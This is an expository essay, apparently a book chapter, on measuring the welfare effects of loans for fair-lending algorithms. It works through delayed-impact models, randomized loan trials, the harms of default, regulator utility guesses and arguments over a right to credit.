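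### Credit scores as a measure of benefit

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled how one round of lending changes each group's average credit score. In their simulation a borrower who repays gains 75 points, a borrower who defaults loses 150, and a refusal changes nothing. For someone with repayment probability $p$, the expected change is

$$75p - 150(1-p) = 225p - 150$$

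This is positive when $p$ is above two thirds, so the borrower's break-even point is about 0.67.

Liu and colleagues used the same US credit scores as Hardt and colleagues, with a population that was 18% Black and 82% white. One simulated lender lost 4 times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, so it broke even on borrowers with an 80% chance of repaying. Another lost 10 times as much and broke even at about 91%. Both break-even points are higher than the borrower's, so when these lenders maximize profit, they approve only people whose scores should rise on average. Liu and colleagues prove that profit maximization cannot lower a group's average score when the lender's break-even point is higher than the borrower's. This might not be true of a lender with good collateral, which loses less on a default.

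At the ratio of 4, equal approval rates lowered the Black group's average score. Equal opportunity and profit maximization changed it by about the same amount, and neither lowered it. At the ratio of 10, none of the policies lowered it.

The relative size of the groups explains much of this. A lender that must approve the same share of each group expands until the next loans in the two groups, taken together, earn nothing. With a profit of 1 and a loss of 4, a loan earns $5p - 4$ on average. If $p_B$ and $p_W$ are the repayment chances of the marginal Black and white borrowers, the lender stops where

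$$0.18\,p_B + 0.82\,p_W = 0.8$$

White applicants outnumber Black applicants by more than four to one, so the lender loses more money by turning away good white applicants than by approving risky Black applicants. It therefore barely cuts its white approvals and lowers its score cutoff for Black applicants a lot. If the marginal white borrower has an 85% chance of repaying, the marginal Black borrower has only a 57% chance and loses 21 points on average. Once such losses outweigh the gains of safer Black borrowers, the Black group's average score falls. If the two groups were equally large, the marginal Black borrower would have a 75% chance of repaying and would still gain.

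The stricter lender has a larger buffer, since its marginal Black borrower's chance of repaying would fall below 67% only if its marginal white borrower's chance were above 96%.

Liu and colleagues suggest replacing the rate criteria with a cutoff for the disadvantaged group that raises its average score as much as possible within a limit on lost profit. They also point out that if a lender underestimates a group's ability to repay, extra approvals are more likely to help.

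Their warning about equal approval could be right, but the numbers behind it are weak. They assumed the 75 and the 150 rather than estimating them. If a default lowered the borrower's score by only 75 points, the borrower would break even at a 50% chance of repayment. The default data are also too broad, as they were for Hardt and colleagues, because they count people who fell behind on any account. Treating that as the risk of default on a new loan greatly overstates how many people the loan would hurt.

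### Simulations over longer periods

Over many rounds of lending, the result also depends on how people respond to approval. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, track the share of each group that can repay. Approval might make people better able to repay later, or it might make them less motivated to stay creditworthy.

Suppose that 90% of approved people who can repay will still be able to next time, and 40% of the other approved people will become able to. For refused people, the figures are 70% and 20%. The share of people able to repay then settles at 80% in a group the lender always approves and 40% in a group it always refuses. If the figures for approval and refusal are swapped, so are these results. Zhang and colleagues find that the same fairness constraint can narrow or widen the long-run gap between groups, depending on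 how approval and refusal affect people's ability to repay.

*Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) simulates Liu and colleagues' model over several rounds and lets the credit bureau raise low scores. In this simulation, requiring equal approval rates is more sensitive to the change in scores than requiring equal opportunity, because it leads the bank to approve more people whose raised scores overstate their ability to repay. In the simulations in *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending*, the disadvantaged group's scores barely improved over repeated lending cycles, with or without a fairness rule.

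A lender can also recover the cost of a fairer policy over time. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* adapts Liu and colleagues' model to study when this happens. At the first lender's break-even point of 80%, a loan raises the borrower's score by 30 points on average, which makes the next loan to that borrower less risky. On the US scores, policies that gave fairness very little weight ended up worse for both the lender and borrowers than fairer policies did, provided the lender counted only the results of loans it made.

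If the lender instead counts its prediction errors, its accuracy can improve while its borrowers become worse off. It is hard to predict whether someone with a 50% chance of repaying will repay. If a default cuts that chance to 10%, the lender can refuse the person's next application and will be right about 90% of the time.

Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, simulated a lender that learns from experience and serves 12,000 men and 12,000 women. Repaying a loan makes people wealthier, and a group applies more often when it is wealthier or has had more approvals. The table gives the results for their best learning method:

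| What the lender pursues | Final wealth gap between men and women | Lender's profit, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| Profit alone | 1,181 | 7.5 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal approval of creditworthy applicants | 1,087 | 7.4 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal wealth | 47 | 4.9 |

The equal-opportunity penalty did little because the lender soon satisfied it. Men started out richer and eventually filed four times as many applications as women, so they still got four times as many loans at equal approval rates. Approving nearly everyone was worse, with a gap of more than 3,000.

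This is a good argument for measuring outcomes as well as decisions. But in the simulation, a default leaves the borrower as wealthy as before, so the borrower's break-even point is zero and no loan can do harm. Palit and colleagues conclude that penalizing the wealth gap avoids the problem Liu and colleagues identified, but their model leaves out the harm from default that caused that problem.

Better information is a safer remedy because it works no matter how bad a default is. In *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness*, Garg, Kim and Reingold (2019) prove that if calibrated scores gain new information without losing any of the old, the lender approves at least as many repayers and no more defaulters at any given approval rate.

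### Randomly approved loans in South Africa

In late 2004 a South African lender used a computer to reopen some loan applications it had rejected. Karlan and Zinman designed the trial, followed the applicants, and reported on them in *Expanding Credit Access* (2007). The lender made four-month loans to working people at an annual rate of 200%. The median loan in the trial was $127, about 40% of the median borrower's monthly income.

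Loan officers at eight branches divided rejected first-time applicants into hopeless cases and near misses. Software then picked 325 of the 787 near misses at random for approval. The officers still made the final decisions and lent to only 53% of those picked. An independent firm surveyed 626 of the 787 households six to twelve months after they applied, and Karlan and Zinman checked credit records for up to 27 months.

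They compared everyone the software picked with everyone it did not, whether or not they got the loan:

| Outcome | Effect of being picked |
|---|---|
| Has a job | +11 percentage points |
| Someone in the household went hungry in the past month | −5.8 percentage points |
| Household income is above the poverty line | +7.4 percentage points |
| Mental health, from scales of depression and stress | −0.15 standard deviations |
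| All survey outcomes combined | +0.07 standard deviations |
| Has a credit score about a year later | +7.9 percentage points |
| Level of the credit score, for people who have one | No detectable change |

The results for poverty and mental health fall just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. The effects on people who borrowed were probably about twice as large, since only about half of those picked got loans. All the applicants had jobs when they applied, so the loans seem to have helped people keep their jobs, perhaps by paying for transport or car repairs.

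The trial also provides a check on Liu and colleagues' assumptions. Borrowers repaid 71.5% of the marginal loans in full. At that rate, a gain of 75 points for repaying and a loss of 150 for defaulting would produce an average gain of 11 points per borrower, or between 5 and 6 across everyone picked. The trial could rule out a fall of more than about 11 points, but a rise this small would be hard to detect. The result is compatible with the prediction but does little to confirm it.

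A bigger problem is using credit scores to measure welfare at all. Among applicants who had a score, higher scores were associated with slightly lower well-being on the combined survey index (correlation −0.10). The loans improved people's lives on average without changing their scores, so a simulation that tracked only scores would have missed the benefit.

The positive average also puts a rough limit on how much default harmed borrowers. If a borrower gains $R$ from repaying a loan and loses $D$ from defaulting, the average gain is $0.715R - 0.285D$, which is positive only if $D$ is less than about 2.5 times $R$. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' ratio of 2 and with any smaller ratio.

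The average could still hide serious harm to the borrowers who defaulted. Comparing them with those who repaid would not isolate the loan's effect, because people often default after losing a job or falling ill, which would have hurt them even without the loan. The right comparison is with rejected applicants who would have defaulted if given a loan, but nobody can tell who they are.

The lender made about $32 on each of these loans, by Karlan and Zinman's cautious estimate. A loan of 1,000 rand brought in 1,470 if the borrower repaid in full, so the lender would break even if 68% of borrowers repaid in full and the rest repaid nothing. The applicants were below the officers' cutoff but above the lender's break-even point. The trial is therefore good evidence for relaxing an overcautious cutoff on small instalment loans to people with jobs, but not for making loans that lose money.

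The high interest rate made this possible. Raising the rate lowers the chance of repayment at which the lender breaks even, because each repaid loan earns more, but raises the chance at which the borrower does, because a repaid loan is worth less to them. At 10% interest, the lender would have needed 91% of borrowers to repay to break even. Someone with a 75% chance of repaying might benefit more from that cheaper loan, but a lender without a subsidy would not offer it.

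Karlan and Zinman's *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access* reports less encouraging results from a trial with business owners in Manila, where the lender again accepted some marginal applicants at random. There was some evidence that profits rose, but the businesses shrank as owners let go of unproductive workers, and households relied less on formal insurance. The benefits found in South Africa may therefore not extend even to other small loans.

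### Very small digital loans

Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues studied a Nigerian phone-app lender in *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022). Between August 2019 and February 2020, the lender approved half of the 46,937 new applicants in the trial regardless of credit score, unless it suspected fraud. The other half had to pass the normal cutoff. First loans averaged $15, ran for about four weeks and cost 15–22% a month.

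About three months later, the researchers interviewed 1,618 applicants. Among people below the cutoff, automatic approval raised well-being by 0.28 standard deviations, mainly because they reported fewer symptoms of depression. This effect is large compared with the average of 0.17 that Björkegren and colleagues cite for antipoverty programs costing over a thousand dollars per person. But the researchers found no significant effect on income, spending or the ability to cope with a financial shock, and larger loans did no more good than smaller ones. The journal version, *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025), reaches the same conclusions.

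There are two reasons to treat the large effect with caution. The people interviewed had answered a text message invitation, and they make up only about 3% of the trial. Borrowers had also not yet repaid 46% of the credit they had received, so many of them answered the survey while they still had the money and before they had felt the full cost.

The consequences of default were also unusually mild. About 23% of borrowers defaulted at least once, but the lender charged no late fee and only refused to lend to them again. The same loans might have had a different average effect on borrowers if the lender had sued or seized wages.

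Björkegren and colleagues summarize two other studies that measure the effect on marginal applicants directly, by comparing people just above and just below a digital lender's cutoff. In Kenya, Bharadwaj, Jack and Suri found that applicants just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go without something they needed after a financial shock. They had held accounts for at least 18 months, much longer than the Nigerian borrowers. In Malawi, Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson found some improvement in how people rated their own finances. The Kenyan loans cost 7.5% a month and the Malawian ones 10%, roughly half the Nigerian price.

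Blumenstock, Park and Robinson reviewed studies of digital credit and found little evidence of consistent benefits, but no study that showed a statistically significant harm. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Promise and Harms of Digital Credit* reports similar results for the average borrower, but also describes growing problems with debt stress, overcharging and predatory collection. Loans can have a small average benefit and still seriously harm a minority of borrowers.

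The case for lending below the cutoff is therefore reasonable for very small loans with mild penalties for default. Such loans can relieve distress and seem unlikely to do much harm, though there is no good evidence that they make people richer.

### Payday loans

US payday loans are also short and expensive, but the lender can usually collect from the borrower's bank account on payday, and many borrowers renew the loan repeatedly. The evidence on whether these loans help or harm borrowers is mixed.

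The evidence on whether access to payday loans helps borrowers is mixed. Adair Morse (2011) found that payday lenders reduced foreclosures in California communities after natural disasters. Jonathan Zinman (2010) found that Oregon households reported worse finances after the state capped interest rates. But Brian Melzer (2011) found that access made it harder for households to pay their mortgage, rent and utility bills, and Scott Carrell and Zinman (2014) found that it worsened the job performance of US Air Force personnel.

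These studies measure the effect of having payday lenders nearby, so their results combine safe and risky borrowers. Comparisons of applicants just above and below a lender's cutoff are more relevant. Bhutta, Skiba and Tobacman (2015) found that approval had almost no effect on credit scores or other measures of financial health. Skiba and Tobacman (2019) found that approval roughly doubled bankruptcy filings. Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt (2019) found that loans in Britain brought brief relief, followed by a lasting increase in missed payments on other debts.

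Both kinds of US result could be right, because bankruptcy is so rare that a large proportional increase in it can leave the average credit score almost unchanged. But none of the cutoff studies shows a lasting benefit, so they don't support approving people whom a payday lender now refuses.

Borrowers' expectations may partly explain why the Nigerian results look better. Björkegren and colleagues cite research by Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2021) in which inexperienced US payday borrowers underestimated their future borrowing. The Nigerian applicants overestimated theirs, putting the chance of borrowing again within 30 days at 62% on average, when only 42% did. People are more likely to regret an expensive loan if they expect to repay it quickly but then keep renewing it.

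### What default does to people

Trials of loan approval combine the effects on people who repay and people who default. To isolate the harm of default, researchers need to compare people already in financial trouble who face different consequences. American courts make this possible because they often assign cases to judges at random, and some judges are more lenient than others.

Rebecca Diamond, Adam Guren and Rose Tan (2020) used this method to study foreclosures in Cook County, Illinois. Losing a home to foreclosure caused further financial trouble, moves to poorer neighbourhoods and more divorces. The sale price of the house does not reflect these harms to the borrower.

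Will Dobbie and Jae Song (2015) studied Chapter 13 bankruptcy, in which a court stops creditors from collecting while the debtor follows a repayment plan. For people whose case outcome depended on which judge they were assigned, this protection raised earnings by about $5,600 a year. It also cut the risk of foreclosure within five years by 19 percentage points and the risk of death by 1.2 points. Much of the harm of default therefore seems to come from what creditors do afterwards, which a lender or a legislature can change.

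The damage from a bad credit record alone is less certain. In Sweden, Marieke Bos, Emily Breza and Andres Liberman (2018) found that an extra year with a default on record reduced employment by 3 percentage points. In the United States, Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2020) found that removing bankruptcies from credit reports let people borrow more but had no effect on their jobs or earnings. The 150 points that Liu and colleagues subtract for a default could therefore represent a serious loss in one country and a modest one in another.

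The foreclosure results matter most for mortgages, which none of the approval trials covers. Fadina and Schmidt's figures implied that a buyer gains on average from a mortgage if the chance of repayment is above 20%, but the figures left out most of the harms that Diamond and colleagues measured, so the true break-even point is probably higher. A mortgage lender can also recover much of its money by selling the house, so its break-even point may be lower than the borrower's. Without better evidence, the benefits of small loans in South Africa are not a good reason to lend below a mortgage lender's cutoff. The case for doing so would be stronger if the lender also gave struggling borrowers time to catch up or sell.

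### Do loans affect groups differently?

To calculate a utility difference, a lender needs to know what loans do for each group. The evidence on this is very thin.

Karlan and Zinman split their results by sex, income and credit risk. The economic gains were similar for men and women, but the harm to mental health was statistically significant only for women. The research centre J-PAL notes in its summary of the trial that symptoms of depression fell among men even though stress rose. If this difference between men and women is real, women would benefit less from the loans even if both groups had equal approval and repayment rates.

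Björkegren and colleagues found little difference between the loans' effects on men and women in Nigeria, but only about 390 of the people they interviewed were women. The gains appeared larger for people with low credit scores and for unemployed people, enough to close the gap in well-being between unemployed and employed applicants. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance. Neither trial reports effects by race or ethnic group.

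Measuring whether loans affect two groups differently would take larger samples. If the groups are the same size, detecting a difference in effects takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. If 24% of the sample are women, as in the Nigerian survey, it takes about five and a half times as many. For now, anyone who calculates a utility difference has to assume that a repaid loan helps both groups equally and that a default hurts them equally. Any difference in utility then comes entirely from how often each group is approved and how often it repays.

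## Who sets the utility numbers, and what happens when they are wrong

Trials can measure some of what borrowers gain or lose, but someone has to turn those effects into one number for each outcome. A lender that picks the numbers has an interest in the result, and a regulator knows less about the borrowers than the lender does. Either could use several methods, which tend to produce different kinds of error.

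### Five ways to value an outcome

Money is the simplest measure of utility, and Fadina and Schmidt use it for mortgages. It is easy to check and to compare with the lender's losses. But it leaves out anything without a price, and using it assumes a dollar is worth the same to everyone.

*Credit-score changes* are convenient because lenders already record them. But as the South African trial showed, a loan can improve people's lives without detectably changing their scores.

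*Stated preferences* come from asking people, for example in a survey, what risk of default they would accept to get a loan. Someone who would accept a risk of at most 25% values avoiding a default three times as much as getting a loan and repaying it. However, most respondents will never have defaulted and can only imagine it. Applicants who know that the survey will affect lending also have a reason to play down the harm.

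Inferring utilities from borrowers' *choices* avoids the need to ask them. If people apply for a loan, they presumably expect to gain from it. The typical error is to mistake a false belief for a preference. With the example bank's point values, a borrower who believes they have a 90% chance of repaying expects to gain 7 points, but if the true chance is 50%, they lose 5 points on average. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) models a similar error, in which overconfident borrowers misjudge the benefit of paying early. The case for requiring a payment schedule is stronger when there are more of these borrowers, as long as the fee attached to the schedule is small relative to their error.

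A panel's judgment can correct for such mistakes. Hertweck and colleagues define utility as what people have objective reasons to desire, and suggest that borrowers' representatives or experts agree on the numbers. Only the proportions between the numbers matter, so the panel can set refusing a likely defaulter at 0 and a repaid loan at 1, which leaves two numbers to settle. On this scale, Hertweck and colleagues' illustrative values are −0.5 for a default and −0.1 for refusing someone who would have repaid.

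The panel risks substituting its own assumptions for borrowers' experience. Hertweck and colleagues rate the harm of a wrongful refusal so low because they assume that another bank will lend, which may be false if most banks use similar scores. If a wrongful refusal harmed the borrower half as much as a repaid loan benefits them, the borrower's break-even repayment probability would fall from 0.31 to 0.25.

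### The same loss at different levels of wealth

Losing 6,000 is an inconvenience to someone with 60,000 in savings and a disaster to someone with 8,000. Economists often represent this by defining utility as the logarithm of wealth, so that the same percentage change in wealth always changes utility by the same amount.

Suppose a lender approves everyone in two groups, and 80% of each group repay. Repaying leaves a borrower 3,000 better off and defaulting leaves them 6,000 worse off. The average gain is 1,200 in both groups, so the utility difference in money is zero. In logarithms, the result depends on what people had to begin with:

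| Savings before the loan | Average gain in money | Average gain in logarithmic utility | Borrower's break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 (comparison group) | 1,200 | 0.018 | 0.68 |
| 12,000 (protected group, first case) | 1,200 | 0.040 | 0.76 |
| 8,000 (protected group, second case) | 1,200 | −0.022 | 0.81 |

In the second case, the loans harm the protected group on average, and the utility difference is 0.018 + 0.022 = 0.040. A default wipes out three quarters of a protected-group borrower's savings and weighs about 13 times as much as in the comparison group, while a repaid loan weighs only about 6.5 times as much.

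In the first case, though, the protected group gains more than the comparison group. Being poorer makes both gains and losses matter more, and with 12,000 in savings the gains still outweigh the losses. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* also notes that a loan may benefit a less well-off applicant more. Measuring in money therefore does not always understate a poorer group's disadvantage.

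Each outcome is equally common in both groups here, so the example also shows that Fadina and Schmidt's guarantee of equal utility can fail when the value of an outcome depends on wealth.

### One applicant, three verdicts

The choice of numbers can decide whether a loan counts as a benefit at all. Take an applicant with a 50% chance of repaying, and apply the values from three papers described earlier:

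| Source of the values | Harm of a default, relative to the benefit of a repaid loan | Borrower's break-even probability | Average effect of a loan at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fadina and Schmidt, mortgages | 0.25 | 0.20 | Gains 45,000 |
| Hertweck and colleagues, German loans | 0.45 | 0.31 | Gains 3 points |
| Liu and colleagues, credit scores | 2 | 0.67 | Loses 37.5 score points |

Call the ratio in the second column $h$. For this applicant, everything depends on whether $h$ is above or below 1.

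If a lender approves 20 more such people per 100 applicants in the protected group, the utility difference falls by 9,000 on the first set of values and by 0.6 points on the second, but rises by 7.5 score points on the third. An auditor could therefore praise or condemn the same policy, depending on which set they used.

Some of the disagreement is reasonable, because a mortgage differs from a small consumer loan. But none of the three papers estimated its values from borrowers' outcomes. The South African trial can't show which values are right either, because it suggested only that $h$ was below about 2.5 for one kind of loan, which is consistent with all three papers.

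### A regulator that has to guess

In *Protecting the Protected Group*, Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019) work out when a rule based on guessed utilities still helps the group it is meant to protect.

The model has a bank, borrowers and a regulator. The bank knows each applicant's chance of repaying and cares only about profit. Borrowers get some utility from a loan and zero from a refusal. The regulator wants the two groups to have equal average utility but doesn't know the true utility values, so it uses its own. The bank then chooses the most profitable policy that gives the groups equal average utility under the regulator's values.

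For an applicant in group $a$, let $r$ be the bank's expected profit on a loan and $\bar{u}$ the expected utility that the regulator assigns to it. The bank's best policy is to approve the applicant if

$$r > \lambda_a \bar{u}$$

and to refuse if the inequality goes the other way, with a possible lottery for ties. The number $\lambda_a$ acts as a price on utility, and each group has its own. For the group that is worse off on the regulator's numbers, it is zero or negative. At −0.1, for example, the bank would accept a loss of up to 80 on a loan with an assumed utility of 800. For the better-off group the price is zero or positive, so the bank turns down loans that earn too little for the utility they provide.

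### A wrong guess that does harm

Ben-Porat and colleagues give an example, with 420 people in each group, in which the rule hurts the disadvantaged group. The comparison group has 280 people with a 75% chance of repaying and 140 with a 25% chance. The protected group has 140 people who are certain to repay and 280 who are certain to default. The bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 2 on a default, so it breaks even when the chance of repayment is two thirds. It therefore approves 280 people in the comparison group and 140 in the protected group.

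Suppose every loan is truly worth 1 point to the borrower, even one that ends in default. The protected group is then disadvantaged because it receives half as many loans as the comparison group. But the regulator assumes that only repaid loans matter and requires equal opportunity. By that measure the comparison group is disadvantaged, because the bank approves 210 of that group's 245 repayers (86%) and all 140 repayers in the protected group.

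The bank could equalize the rates by lending to the other 140 people in the comparison group, at a loss of 175. It loses only 20 if it instead refuses 20 of the protected group's perfectly safe applicants, so it refuses them. This further reduces lending to the group that already had fewer loans.

The example doesn't need the implausible assumption that a default is as good for the borrower as a repaid loan. The protected group is truly worse off under the bank's original policy whenever a default harms a borrower less than a repaid loan helps. In two of the three papers in the table above, $h$ is less than 1.

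### When a rough guess is good enough

The main theorem shows that if the same group is disadvantaged under both the regulator's utility numbers and the true ones, the rule cannot lower that group's true average utility.

The proof uses a curve for each group that shows the bank's maximum profit at each level of assumed utility. Each curve peaks at the bank's original policy. When both groups must have the same utility, total profit is highest between the two peaks, so assumed utility rises for the worse-off group and falls for the better-off group. The bank also keeps lending to everyone in the worse-off group whom it approved before, so that group can only gain loans. If loans don't hurt people on average, the group cannot end up worse off.

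A group that "cannot lose" may still gain nothing. Suppose that in the previous example a default does twice as much harm as a repaid loan does good. The comparison group is now the disadvantaged one, as the regulator guessed, but the bank still responds by levelling down, refusing 20 safe people in the other group.

A more serious problem is the assumption that loans never hurt borrowers on average. Ben-Porat and colleagues defend it by arguing that no rational person would apply for a loan they expected to be bad for them. They add in their conclusion that allowing negative utilities would not change their results, but in the case of the example bank it does.

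Suppose the example bank earns 2 on a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default. It still lends only to applicants who score 90%. The regulator is right that the protected group is worse off, but it assumes that all loans are equally good and requires equal approval rates. Lending to someone who scores 40% costs the bank 1 on average, while refusing someone who scores 90% costs it 1.5. The bank therefore meets the requirement by making the 40 extra loans to the protected group. On the original point values, these loans lower the group's average from 2.8 points to −0.4.

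A regulator therefore has to know which group is worse off and whether the extra loans would help. If many applicants are overconfident, the fact that they applied is weak evidence that the loans would help.

Ben-Porat and colleagues also ask how accurate the numbers must be. If every assumed value is within a factor of $\alpha$ of the true one, and the groups' assumed averages differ by more than a factor of $\alpha^2$, the regulator has identified the right group. At the example bank, the averages differ by a factor of 2, so errors of up to about 40% should be acceptable.

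But the proof works only if no outcome has a negative value. Suppose the regulator is wrong by a factor of 1.4, in opposite directions for the two groups. In the comparison group, a repaid loan is actually worth 7.1 points and a default is worth −28. In the protected group, a repaid loan is worth 14 and a default −14.3. The true averages are then 2.9 for the comparison group and 4.5 for the protected group, so the regulator has picked the wrong group.

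Their guarantee for a bank that uses estimated utilities and profits is also loose. If utilities and profits are on a scale with a maximum of 1, the groups are equally large and the average error is 0.01, the guarantee still allows a utility gap of 0.98. The average error would have to be about 0.0001 to bring that limit below 0.1.

They also warn that forbidding a bank to consider an applicant's group can reduce lending to both groups, a warning that doesn't depend on the utility numbers. Suppose applicants with children have a two-thirds chance of repaying in one group and a one-third chance in the other, and the reverse is true for applicants without children. A bank that breaks even at 60% would lend to half of each group. If the law forbids it to consider the group, every applicant appears to have a 50% chance of repaying, so it lends to nobody.

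### What a refusal costs

Ben-Porat and colleagues set the value of a refusal at zero, as most of this literature does. But refused applicants often try again, after paying off debts or finding a co-borrower. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* measures how much they would have to change. If $\delta_j$ is the change in item $j$ of the application and $w_j$ is a weight for how hard that item is to change, an applicant's effort is

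$$\min_{\delta}\ \sqrt{\sum_j w_j\,\delta_j^2}$$

over all the feasible changes that would lead to approval. Items that nobody can change, such as the purpose of the loan, get enormous weights. A second version allows one change to cause others, as when a higher income reduces the ratio of debt to income, and counts only the changes the applicant makes directly.

The study used 9,195 US mortgages made in 2018. About 93% of both women and men repaid without falling 90 days behind. Yet women the model would refuse were farther from approval than refused men, even when the model approved both groups at equal rates. Penalizing this gap during training cut it by more than half, with only modest changes in accuracy. In the second version, the penalty cut the gap by more than 90%, but the lender's expected losses rose.

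The size of the original gap is uncertain because it varied widely across the five runs. The data also contain no applicants whom a lender refused; the "refused" people are borrowers who got a mortgage but whom the model would have turned down. The study sensibly treats an effort gap as a reason to investigate, since one group may be farther from approval because its loans are riskier.

The weights are as open to dispute as any utility. They could come from the lender, from data on what applicants manage to do, or from the applicant. The study lists five plans for one refused applicant with an income of $92,000. One plan requires about $7,000 more income and 14 more points of credit score. Another requires about $99,000 more income and 6 more points, along with a larger cut in the debt ratio. Few applicants would agree with the study's measure that the second plan takes only 1% more effort,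 since it would more than double the applicant's income.

The utility difference can still include effort directly, as points subtracted for each refusal. The example bank refuses 20 of 100 people in the comparison group and 60 of 100 in the protected group. If each refusal subtracts 1 point, the utility difference rises from 2.8 to 3.2. If each refusal subtracts 2 points in the protected group and still 1 in the comparison group, the difference rises to 3.8. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* compares only the average effort per refused applicant, so its measure would show no gap when each refusal subtracts 1 point in both groups, although the protected group bears three times the total effort.

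### Car loans in Canada

A study of more than 50,000 Canadian car loans used expected utility to compare men and women. According to a University of Bath news release, *AI can mitigate bias against women in loan decisions* (2024), the original paper is *Optimizing Pricing Delegation to External Sales Forces via Commissions*, by Christopher Amaral and colleagues in *Production and Operations Management*. Amaral describes the results in an article for a general audience.

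Car dealers' sales staff arrange the loans, and lenders pay them commissions that affect the interest rates they offer. The measure of utility reflects the interest rate, the chance of approval and the effort the salesperson makes, among other things. Amaral reports in *AI lending will make finance deals even more unfair for women* that loans had 68% lower expected utility for women than for men.

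The researchers then estimated what would happen if lenders used machine learning to set the commissions. Profits would rise by 8%, while expected utility would fall by 17% for men and 42% for women. Amaral suspects that the model learned from past bad deals that women tolerate worse offers, but the researchers did not test this. With an added rule that women must not become worse off, profits would still rise by 4%, but men would be worse off.

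If fairness is measured by the difference in utility between men and women, lending can appear fairer even when women become worse off relative to men. With men's original utility set at 100, women's is 32. Under the new commissions, men's falls to 83 and women's to about 19. The difference shrinks from 68 to about 64 because men lose more utility, but women lose a larger share of theirs and now get 22% of what men get instead of 32%. With the rule that protects women, the difference shrinks further, although no borrower gains anything and the lender keeps the money.

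Which measure is better, the difference or the ratio, depends partly on what zero means. A ratio such as "68% lower" makes sense only if zero has a definite meaning, such as being no better off than without the loan. The difference between two groups doesn't depend on where zero is set.

### Working with ranges

An honest audit would report a range for the utility difference, because both the utilities and the probabilities are uncertain. When all refusals have the same value $U_0$, the earlier formula for the difference reduces to

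$$UD = (U_R - U_D)\,\Delta p_R + (U_D - U_0)\,\Delta a$$

where $\Delta p_R$ and $\Delta a$ are again the gaps between the groups in repaid loans and in approvals. Fadina and Schmidt find the largest possible value by taking the top of each interval for the comparison group and the bottom for the protected group. As the mortgage example showed, this fails if default is worse than refusal. The second term is then largest when the comparison group's approval rate is at the *bottom* of its interval and the protected group's is at the top.

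Suppose each share in that example could be wrong by two percentage points. Their formula gives a maximum of 150,000 × 0.08 − 30,000 × 0.04 = 10,800, but the correct maximum is 12,000 + 1,200 = 13,200. The minimum is −1,200, so the central estimate of 6,000 is compatible with no disadvantage. This range is cautious, because approvals and repaid loans involve the same people, so the errors in these shares are unlikely to all be at their worst at the same time.

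A range for each utility can be more informative than a single best guess. At the example bank, if a repaid loan is worth 10 points and a default subtracts $D$ points, the utility difference is $3.6 - 0.04D$. The protected group is worse off unless a default subtracts more than 90 points, nine times the benefit of a repaid loan, so people who disagree strongly about $D$ can still agree that the group is worse off. It is much harder to tell whether a particular remedy would help, because the 40 extra loans that would equalize approval rates benefit the group only if $D$ is below about 6.7.

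Missing data on refused applicants adds to the uncertainty. The formula above avoids one source of this uncertainty by giving every refusal the same value. If refusing someone who would have repaid counts as a loss of 1 point, the auditor has to know how many such people there are. There could be 0 to 20 per 100 applicants in the comparison group and 0 to 60 per 100 in the protected group, so the bank's utility difference could be anywhere from 2.6 to 3.4. If the loss is 5 points, the range widens to 1.8 to 5.8.

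The second effect arises when someone proposes lending to people the bank now refuses. Suppose a default counts as a loss of 5 points, and the bank knows only that between 30% and 50% of these applicants would repay. Making the 40 extra loans would then change the protected group's average by between −0.2 and +1 point. The bank could find out whether the loans help by lending to a few of these applicants at random, but not by improving the utility numbers.

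## What lenders owe the people they accept or refuse

A bank that knew exactly how much each loan would help or harm the borrower would still have to decide what it owed the applicant. Some writers think people have a right to credit. Others think a lender must sometimes refuse to make a profitable loan, even to someone who wants it.

### Is there a right to credit?

Muhammad Yunus, who founded Grameen Bank in Bangladesh and won the 2006 Nobel Peace Prize, argued in the 1980s that credit is a human right. He meant *microcredit*, small loans that poor people, mostly women, can use to start businesses. In *Credit Is Not a Right*, Gershman and Morduch (2011) reconstruct his argument as follows: people have a right to food, shelter and health care, and credit is so good at lifting them out of poverty that they must have a right to it too.

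The economist Marek Hudon weighed this argument in a paper that MicroCapital's *PAPER WRAP-UP* summarizes. In its favour, poor people often exercise their right to work through self-employment, which requires capital. But nobody is clearly responsible for providing the loans, a duty to lend might violate the lender's own rights, and borrowers can end up with too much debt. Hudon therefore rejects a basic right to credit and proposes a "goal-right", which would make universal access a high priority but not a binding rule.

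The danger to borrowers is the most serious of these objections because it remains even when someone is willing to lend. A loan, unlike food or schooling provided as a right, has to be repaid. Gershman and Morduch cite a study of small businesses in Sri Lanka after the 2004 tsunami. Extra capital substantially raised average profits for businesses run by men, but half of the women in the study earned negative returns on it. Interest on a loan would have added to their losses. The philosopher Tom Sorell reports in *Is there a human right to microcredit?* (University of Birmingham, 2011) that the Bangladeshi organization BRAC came to see loans as a later step for the very poorest, who may first need a gift of food or money.

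Gershman and Morduch also ask who would have to honour a right to credit. Human rights usually place duties on governments, so the government would become the lender of last resort to the poor, yet Yunus considers governments bad at lending. Gershman and Morduch find a right to non-discrimination easier to defend, and it doesn't depend on loans being a cure for poverty. It would abolish rules that require a husband's signature on a wife's loan, for example, and perhaps help people get the identity documents that lenders demand.

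Meyer, in *The Right to Credit*, defends a narrower right on different grounds. Imagine a baker whose shop would make money but who has no collateral to borrow against. Other people own the money the baker needs, and the state uses force to protect their ownership. Meyer holds that such a system is legitimate only if no citizen could reasonably reject it. The baker could reasonably reject a system without a right to credit, because adding the right would ease the baker's exclusion without placing as heavy a burden on anyone else.

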